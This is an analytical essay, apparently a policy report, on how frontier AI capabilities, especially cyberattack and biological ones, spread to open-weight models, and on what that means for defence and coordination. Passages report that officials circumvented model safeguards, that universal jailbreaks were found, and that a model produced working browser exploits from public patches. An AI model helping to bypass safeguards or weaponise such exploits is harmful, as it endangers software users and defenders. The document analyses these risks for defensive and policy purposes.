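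Kokotajlo and his colleagues now favour a plan that doesn't depend on a lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that they want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries advance slowly and let outsiders check everything except the weights.

A company that can't get such an agreement could still stop and let its rivals overtake it. The AI2040 roadmap discusses a leader that moves all its resources to safety research and offers the results to whoever finishes first. Giving up so much would also show governments that the company meant its warnings. But the rivals might not use the research properly, and the roadmap considers it quite unlikely that a chief executive would agree to this.

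## How long do defenders have before a dangerous capability spreads?

A lag of a few months between leading and open models gives AI companies little time for safety research, but people outside those companies can also use it to prepare. Once a leading model can do something dangerous, software makers, hospitals and governments know roughly what criminals will be able to do when a similar open model appears. In 2026 tests of cyberattack capabilities, open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones. Software makers can fix many flaws in that time, but most defences against a biological weapon take longer to build.

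### Preparing for a capability instead of containing it

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, called the time before a dangerous capability spreads an adaptation buffer. She was answering people who wanted to keep dangerous models away from criminals indefinitely, including Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Toner agreed that the danger was real but thought their remedy would fail, because any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* adds that real nuclear controls were enormously costly, and were somewhat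 enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made a more general case for preparation. By adaptation they mean reducing the expected harm from AI, given which capabilities exist and who has them. They distinguish measures that make a harmful use harder to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, let very few people see the most sensitive files, and mix some false documents in with the real ones so that a thief can't rely on what he steals.

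None of this requires new technology, but someone has to notice the threat, choose a response and pay for it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

In Toner's account, the buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it is widely available. Defenders can therefore gain time from better forecasts as well as from slower releases. If testers foresee a capability three months before a leading model has it, and an open model has it five months after the leading one, defenders have eight months. If nobody notices the capability until two months after the leading model has it, they have three months.

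Toner acknowledged that this might not be enough, because several new dangers might arrive at once, or someone might find a way to make an already public model much better at hacking. Something close to the second case happened in 2026, when Moonshot's further training made Kimi K3 much better at exploiting real software flaws within about three months. Toner also limited the argument to misuse by people, since society has long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools but none of adapting to machines that escape human control.

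### The interval for cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, published its first estimate of how long defenders have in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts.

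| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months before | More than 7 months |

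AISI summarised this as a lag of four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 but is too short for DeepSeek's result on the network. In AISI's unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. On separate tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

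AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, because it has fewer network tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so real, well-defended networks would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

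CAISI, the American counterpart, likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. In October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models, at about the level they had reached in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came after that and made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI had warned that its July result didn't predict whether open models would make the same jumps. The lag may therefore have grown again after shrinking, although AISI and Epoch AI used different tests.

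### How Anthropic used the interval

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but kept it off the market (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic considered it the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Through Project Glasswing, the company let trusted defenders use the model to look for flaws before criminals had anything similar. A software developer writing as jyn reports in *a year to fix security* that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, worked with companies, foundations, governments and charities. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al. 2026).

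Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser shows most clearly what defenders fixed. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* cites Mozilla's count of 423 security bugs fixed in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. The monthly rate therefore rose roughly fourteenfold. The Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview.

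Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the company's results partly to the new model and partly to better methods of directing AI models and filtering their reports. Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, had already found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February, more than people had reported in any month of 2025. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) includes a sceptical view that people can find many of these bugs without Mythos. If so, attackers didn't have to wait for an open model as good as Mythos to find those bugs, and defenders had less time to fix them than it seemed.

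Finding a flaw also protects nobody until users install the fix. On 29 April, a reader commented on Schneier's post *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that it was a reminder to update Firefox on an Android phone. The update had been available for two weeks, but its notes mentioned only "behind-the-scenes updates" to keep browsing smooth.

Whether open models have reached Mythos Preview's level is disputed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement, and Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work, but less well. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 simulated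 multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but trailed the leading models.

An open model as good as Mythos Preview would have been due between early October and early November if the lag was six to seven months, as Epoch AI puts it. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 4 November, and early results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at finding and exploiting flaws. Glasswing's members therefore had between four and a half and seven months before an open model matched Mythos Preview, or longer if K3.1 Pro also falls short.

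Z.ai copied the idea on a much smaller scale. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 during the two-week delay before it published the weights. An observer quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as a reason for such a delay. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but far too short for a hospital to replace its old equipment. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the companies' best models for exploiting flaws.

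A limited release also leaves out most defenders. A small company outside Glasswing may not get such a tool until an open model appears, when criminals get it too. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, and The Next Web mentions that Cisco has released open models for finding vulnerabilities in code.

### When a fix helps the attacker

Besides the months before a capability spreads, the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users also matters. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can often see a fix before users receive the update containing it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use that gap. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in under two days and for about $1,000 each.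 The fastest attempt took 12 hours. An attacker could have read a user's files and stolen their saved passwords just by getting them to visit a malicious page.

Setting up the experiments cost more than $100,000, so a beginner could not have succeeded just by spending $1,000. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues don't think this shows Chrome is safe from better models. They make no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

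Their result changes what defenders should do with the months they have. If a fix becomes public just after one weekly update and reaches users in the next, an attacker who needs two days to build an attack from it has five days left to use it. Even people who update immediately are exposed, and a company that fixes 423 bugs in a month may give attackers many such opportunities. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but it published some of the Mythos findings early because it wanted other software makers to act.

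### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the earlier rate, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

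The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the timing doesn't prove that this model caused it. The Centre found attackers using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to other models, so some of the attacks may have depended on closed models. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind. It also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

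This supports Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that widely available models were a more urgent problem than the one Anthropic had withheld. An attacker who relies on old weaknesses doesn't need the best model. The capability for such attacks has already spread, and the main defence is to do what security agencies have recommended for years.

The Centre's view is reassuring for organisations that follow its advice, but many don't. Good practice also has to improve as attacks become more frequent. If an organisation faces 1,000 attempts a year and stops 99% of them, ten succeed. If AI makes attacks so cheap that the organisation faces 5,000, then 50 succeed, and it would have to stop 99.8% to get back to ten.

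### Why biological defence is slower

A software maker can write a fix once and send it to everyone. Anthropic reports that Mozilla shipped fixes for the flaws found with Opus 4.6 to hundreds of millions of users in a single Firefox release. Medicine has no equivalent way to deliver a fix. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was far less time than any earlier vaccine had taken, and most people waited longer for a dose. An open model four to seven months behind the frontier would have arrived well before the vaccines were authorised.

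Defenders against a biological attack also know less about what to prepare for. A software maker can use the new model to find the flaws in its own code that an attacker would find. A health agency that knows a model could help someone make a dangerous virus still doesn't know which virus to expect, so it needs defences that work against many. Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert in either field, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing drugs that work against whole groups of viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. A government could order masks within months, but developing new drugs and building the capacity to make them quickly takes years.

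Some computer systems are also slow to defend. Toner worried that changing security practices at power companies and other critical services might be extremely difficult. But an organisation that suffers a cyberattack can often restore its systems from backups, whereas an infectious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped.

According to Toner, the interval for biology had already begun in 2025. OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models on biology tasks, so much of that interval has probably passed. The practical difficulty of laboratory work still gives defenders some time.

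A delay of several months helps protect software if the makers of important programs get the model early and users install the fixes. The same delay is too short to build biological defences from nothing, so governments would have to start building general defences before any model has the capability they fear. Developers also have a stronger reason to withhold the weights of a model with dangerous biological skills than those of a model whose main danger is finding software flaws that others can fix.

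## Who must agree for coordination to work?

How many developers have to agree on a limit depends on the danger. Some dangers come only from the most capable systems, such as an AI that could take over AI research and design its own successors. At first only a few developers could build such a system, so if they all hold back, the danger can't arise until others catch up. Other dangers come from any model above a fixed level of ability. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus remains useful to that person after better models appear, so the limit fails if a single developer publishes such a model's weights.

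While only the leading developers have a capability, an agreement among them is enough. Going by the lags measured in 2026, open developers reach the same capability within about three to eight months, and then every one of them has to agree too.

### The arithmetic of many parties

If each developer that could publish a dangerous model independently holds back with probability 0.9, the chance that all n hold back is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three developers and 35% for ten. To reach 73% with ten developers, each would have to hold back with probability 0.97. The decision recurs with every new generation of models, and even with three developers, the chance that all of them hold back four times in a row is only 28%.

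Real developers don't decide independently. Suppose ten developers work in two countries, and each government independently has a 0.9 probability of restraining all of its own developers. The chance that all ten hold back is then 0.9², or 81%. The chance of success therefore depends on the number of separate decisions, which may be much smaller than the number of developers. Influence between companies can also make restraint less likely, because one company's release can lead others to release too. Baidu, for example, gave up its defence of closed models after DeepSeek succeeded with open ones.

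### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even if every developer means well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one member of a group can act alone, and the members judge the action's value differently, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic member, who is also the most likely to have overestimated its benefits. Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, because a single developer can do it and it can't be reversed.

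Suppose publishing some model has a true value of −1, so it does more harm than good. Each developer estimates the value with a normally distributed random error (standard deviation 1) and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single developer would publish 16% of the time. The chance that at least one publishes is about 40% with three developers and 82% with ten.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should talk to one another first, or give some weight to others' decisions not to act. In the example, ten developers can bring the risk back to about 16% if each publishes only when its estimate is above 1.1. They would lose little by doing this, because if the true value were +1, the chance that at least one of the ten would still publish is over 99%. But each developer has to hold back in some cases where it thinks publishing would be beneficial, and a competitor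 hoping to win customers has little reason to do that.

The unilateralist's curse is weaker when developers rely on the same evidence, because they tend to make the same errors. If ten developers all made exactly the same error, the chance that at least one would publish would be no higher than with a single developer. Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic one could block publication, and useful models might never be released.

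### Whom the existing rules reach

| Arrangement | Binding? | Whom it covers | Who or what falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | 16 companies at first | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Many open models, for some duties |
| State laws in California and New York | Yes | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Smaller developers, for the main duties |
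| White House cyber reviews, 2026 | No | Certain closed frontier models | Open models, reportedly |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Six companies | All Chinese developers |

According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, 16 companies signed the commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The signatories included Meta, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), so the commitments covered some important open-weight developers.

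The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, mainly keeping technical documentation for regulators and customers. The exemption doesn't cover models classed as a systemic risk, but capable open models such as Kimi K2.5 can fall below the compute threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Act's accompanying voluntary code states that open models are hard to monitor after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards and clear documentation.

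California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company can match a leading model without earning much from it. DeepSeek, for example, gave away R1's weights and sold access at close to cost.

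*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the September accord commits its signatories to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering making the terms binding, and lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the White House meeting. Amazon, which published the best American open model two months later, isn't on that list.

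These arrangements cover the leading American companies fairly well, which helps with dangers that only frontier models pose. They help much less with dangers that any capable model poses, because if one company withholds a model it considers too dangerous, another can still publish a similar one. Özcan and colleagues made this point in July 2025, and it still holds under the rules added since then.

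### Safety frameworks at Chinese developers

Z.ai signed a commitment in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but The Next Web reports that it published none for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer a journalist's questions. Yet it spent two extra weeks testing GLM-5.3, and Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association. These developers take some precautions, but without a published framework, outsiders can't tell what test result would lead them to keep a model's weights private.

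China's government does regulate these companies. Its 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing human control. According to Stanford's Graham Webster, cited in The Next Web, the rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. So China can already make its developers follow safety rules, but it has mostly used that power for other purposes.

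Western open-weight developers' practices have been uneven too. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework, and that Mistral had published only a framework for filtering users' requests.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

A government can quickly stop a closed model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign access, after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

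The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns with Anthropic (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day.

In the same month, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which refused none of the dangerous tasks SaferAI gave it and which the US government had no way to withdraw. The dispute is good evidence that a government can control a closed developer within its borders, but it also shows that this control is uneven. Foreign businesses that lost access to Fable 5 overnight had a new reason to prefer a weaker model that nobody could take away. Other developers had weak safeguards too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in models from xAI and Google.

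### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China while keeping its export controls.

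Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow the race, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning. The objection has some force, because a company in front benefits if everyone slows down equally. As part of his response, Amodei called for laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. It still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had by then delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

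Projects that agree to a shared limit need a common way to measure whether they are within it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, or piece of text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, even though competitors would learn from them how far the company had got.

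Altman and Brockman built on this on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, which would change over time, and said developers should prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, commented that OpenAI's plan was a fancy way of saying there were no limits. His criticism is too harsh if the safeguards have to meet a real standard, but fair if each company can decide for itself whether they are adequate.

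Four days later Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity trend and offered to work on shared measures. But he warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity describes a model after pre-training only, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its model in post-training.

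In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress.

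### What a pact does about a follower

Suppose only the leading American companies sign, and open developers are 8 points behind them on the Epoch index, the average gap in early 2026. If the signatories stop completely and the open developers keep gaining 14 points a year, the open developers catch up in about seven months. If a perplexity cap instead slows the signatories to 52% of that speed, they still gain about 7 points a year, and the open developers catch up in about 14 months. The signatories must then either raise the limit or let an outsider overtake them.

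The pact would still let its members pause for longer than they could alone. A company with a rival one month behind can pause for only a month. If that rival and the other leaders sign too, the company can wait until the first developer outside the pact catches up.

Followers might also be willing to join, depending on the kind of limit. A cap on capability stops the leaders first and doesn't restrict followers until they reach it, so joining helps followers catch up. A limit on the speed of progress that applies equally to everyone keeps followers behind, so leaders are likely to prefer it.

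Compliance with the pact would be easiest to check for open models, which the pact controls least. Anyone who downloads an open base model can measure its perplexity, but by then it is too late to stop the release. To check a closed model, outsiders need the company's own figures, evaluators inside the company, or checks on its chips.

### Washington and Beijing

The spread of language model capabilities makes agreement between the United States and China more necessary. Chinese developers publish the strongest open models, so a limit that binds only American companies would be effective for about as long as it takes Chinese developers to catch up. An agreement between the two governments could also take the place of separate decisions by dozens of companies.

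The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries will speed up work on communication in military crises. The incident channel could keep an accident from becoming a confrontation, but it doesn't limit what either country may build or publish.

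The spread of capabilities also makes such an agreement harder to enforce. As models with a given capability get cheaper to train, inspectors have to watch more data centres, including smaller ones and some in countries that haven't signed. Broad agreement has been hard to get even on general principles. The declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign it.

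Both conclusions can be true because they apply to different agreements. A limit on the largest training runs is still fairly enforceable, since few projects have enough chips for them. A permanent ban on a fixed capability is much harder to enforce, and it can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. The two governments would do better to agree on how fast frontier models advance, and to use the delay to prepare for the capabilities that will spread anyway.

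## Did diffusion refute the few-projects picture or only weaken it?

An agreement among the leading developers is worth negotiating only if they will continue to have something others lack. People who follow the spread of language models disagree about whether they will. Some think diffusion has refuted the few-projects assumption, because near-frontier ability is now a commodity and no small group can decide how it is used. Others think diffusion has only weakened the assumption, because a few developers still reach each new capability first but can't keep it to themselves. A third group thinks a world of few projects has only been delayed, and expects the leaders to pull away.

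### Commodity, catch-up or pull-away

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, makes the boldest case for the commodity view, which holds that training a large model gives a company no lasting advantage. Many organisations publish strong models and describe their methods, so a user who loses one supplier can switch to another. Grogan also argues that a model's ability no longer depends mainly on the size of its pre-training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 and made up the difference in post-training.

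Grogan's evidence on cost is weaker. He compares the $6 million reported for DeepSeek's model with Dario Amodei's forecast of $5–10 billion for a frontier training run in 2025–2026, and concludes that DeepSeek needed about a thousandth of the money. But the $6 million covered only the final training run of a model about as good as one already on sale, while Amodei was forecasting the cost of future models. Grogan also expects governments to develop secret systems that the public can't measure, so even he allows for a few very powerful projects.

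In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argues that by far the most likely future is one where the best open models stay six to nine months behind, while each new closed model makes more valuable tasks possible. He was surprised that open developers kept so close to companies with vastly more resources. He thinks they would need a fundamental innovation to overtake the leaders, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training.

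The view that the leading companies will pull away rests on compute and on AI that helps with AI research. Epoch AI expected in April that these companies would soon have data centres that contain millions of chips and cost tens of billions of dollars each. A company that can run more copies of a better model can also do more research with it, so the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in chips did not. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

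### Why a tenfold advantage can matter less each year

The best theoretical support for the commodity view comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. "Meek" models are those that people train or run on a small budget. The argument starts from a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss falls by about 30% whenever compute rises tenfold.

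Suppose a leader always has ten times as much compute as a follower. Better chips and methods help both equally and count as extra compute in the formula.

| Follower's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10²³ | 2.116 | 1.991 | 0.125 |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1.904 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 1.800 | 1.770 | 0.030 |
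| 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ | 1.749 | 1.734 | 0.015 |

The leader keeps its tenfold advantage throughout, but the difference in loss halves with each row. Gundlach and colleagues assume that chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, so a fixed budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. At that rate, the difference halves in a little over three years.

Leaders also increase their budgets. In the paper's main example, two developers start with $1,000 each, and one multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year while the other keeps spending $1,000. The difference in loss grows for about three years, reaches 0.20, and then shrinks. By year ten it is 0.09, although the first developer is spending more than $300 million. The timing depends heavily on the formula. With the flatter scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the difference would keep growing for about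 ten years.

People who only want to run a model catch up faster than those who want to train one. If running costs fall tenfold, someone can run a model ten times larger for the same money. Developers normally train a model that size on ten times as much text, which takes about a hundred times as much training compute.

Shared progress may be slower than Gundlach and colleagues assume. Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public data and public designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, public methods made training about 1.9 times more efficient each year, and the difference in loss would take four and a half years to halve. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the rate may differ for much larger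 models.

A small difference in loss can also matter. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the judge needs about 43 tokens when the difference is 0.061 and about 180, still only a paragraph or two, when it is 0.015.

The bigger problem is that the formula describes models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that are not in the text. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Two developers' models could therefore converge in loss while one became much more capable than the other.

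### Why the choice of measure decides the answer

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues found that their conclusion depended on how people measure ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calls a measure "meek" if the gap between leader and follower eventually shrinks to nothing, even when the leader's compute grows exponentially faster, and "mighty" if the gap never closes.

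They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek. Nobody can score above 100% on an exam, so a leader close to that score can gain little more while the follower catches up. Under mild conditions, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. That rate is so slow that squaring the compute, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP, raises log log C by only 0.69. Nearly any unlimited measure that people would care about grows faster.

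The same two models can give both results. Suppose a model fails a task if it makes a mistake on any step, and a follower makes mistakes on 1% of steps. If mistakes fall with compute as loss does, a leader with ten times the compute makes them on 0.7% of steps. Suppose shared progress then cuts both rates to a tenth, which takes about 2.8 million times as much effective compute.

| Measure | Follower and leader at first | Gap | Follower and leader later | Gap |
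|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task | 90.4% and 93.2% | 2.8 points | 99.0% and 99.3% | 0.3 points |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success | 69 and 99 steps | 30 steps | 693 and 990 steps | 297 steps |

In both periods, the leader's longest task is about 1.4 times as long as the follower's, and the follower is the same number of months behind. But the difference in length between their longest tasks grows tenfold, which matters to a programmer who wants to hand over the longest possible job. A programmer who checks the model's work every ten steps would soon stop paying extra for the leader's model. Kokotajlo had a similar problem when he confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

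Chess shows both results. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people, though it still helps against other chess programs. The framework doesn't cover winner-take-all contests, because a tiny advantage can decide them.

How we should measure a danger therefore depends on how the harm happens. If a model can guide a novice through making a virus, further improvement may add little to the danger, and developers behind the leaders will eventually have such a model too. With hacking, there is no obvious limit to how many companies attackers can target at once, and their success also depends on how good the defenders' models are. Fogelson and colleagues expect some abilities to be concentrated in a few companies and others to be available to nearly everyone.

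Their proofs concern the very long run. Even on a meek measure, the gap usually grows, possibly for years, before it shrinks. If leaders keep their best methods secret, followers improve more slowly, though they still catch up eventually on a meek measure as long as some progress is shared. That may be too late for someone who fears what a leader could do with a large advantage in 2027.

### Are the leaders accelerating?

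The most striking evidence for the pull-away view comes from OpenAI's pre-training record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times faster, by 0.156 a year. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years. A developer moving steadily along the formula in *Meek Models* would instead see its loss fall more slowly over time.

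On an online forum, gw (2026) argued for a less exciting explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI, on this account, failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research and a great deal of unused computing power all at once. This fits the data well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pre-training at OpenAI had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI says its sample of code is small. If gw is right, the rapid fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

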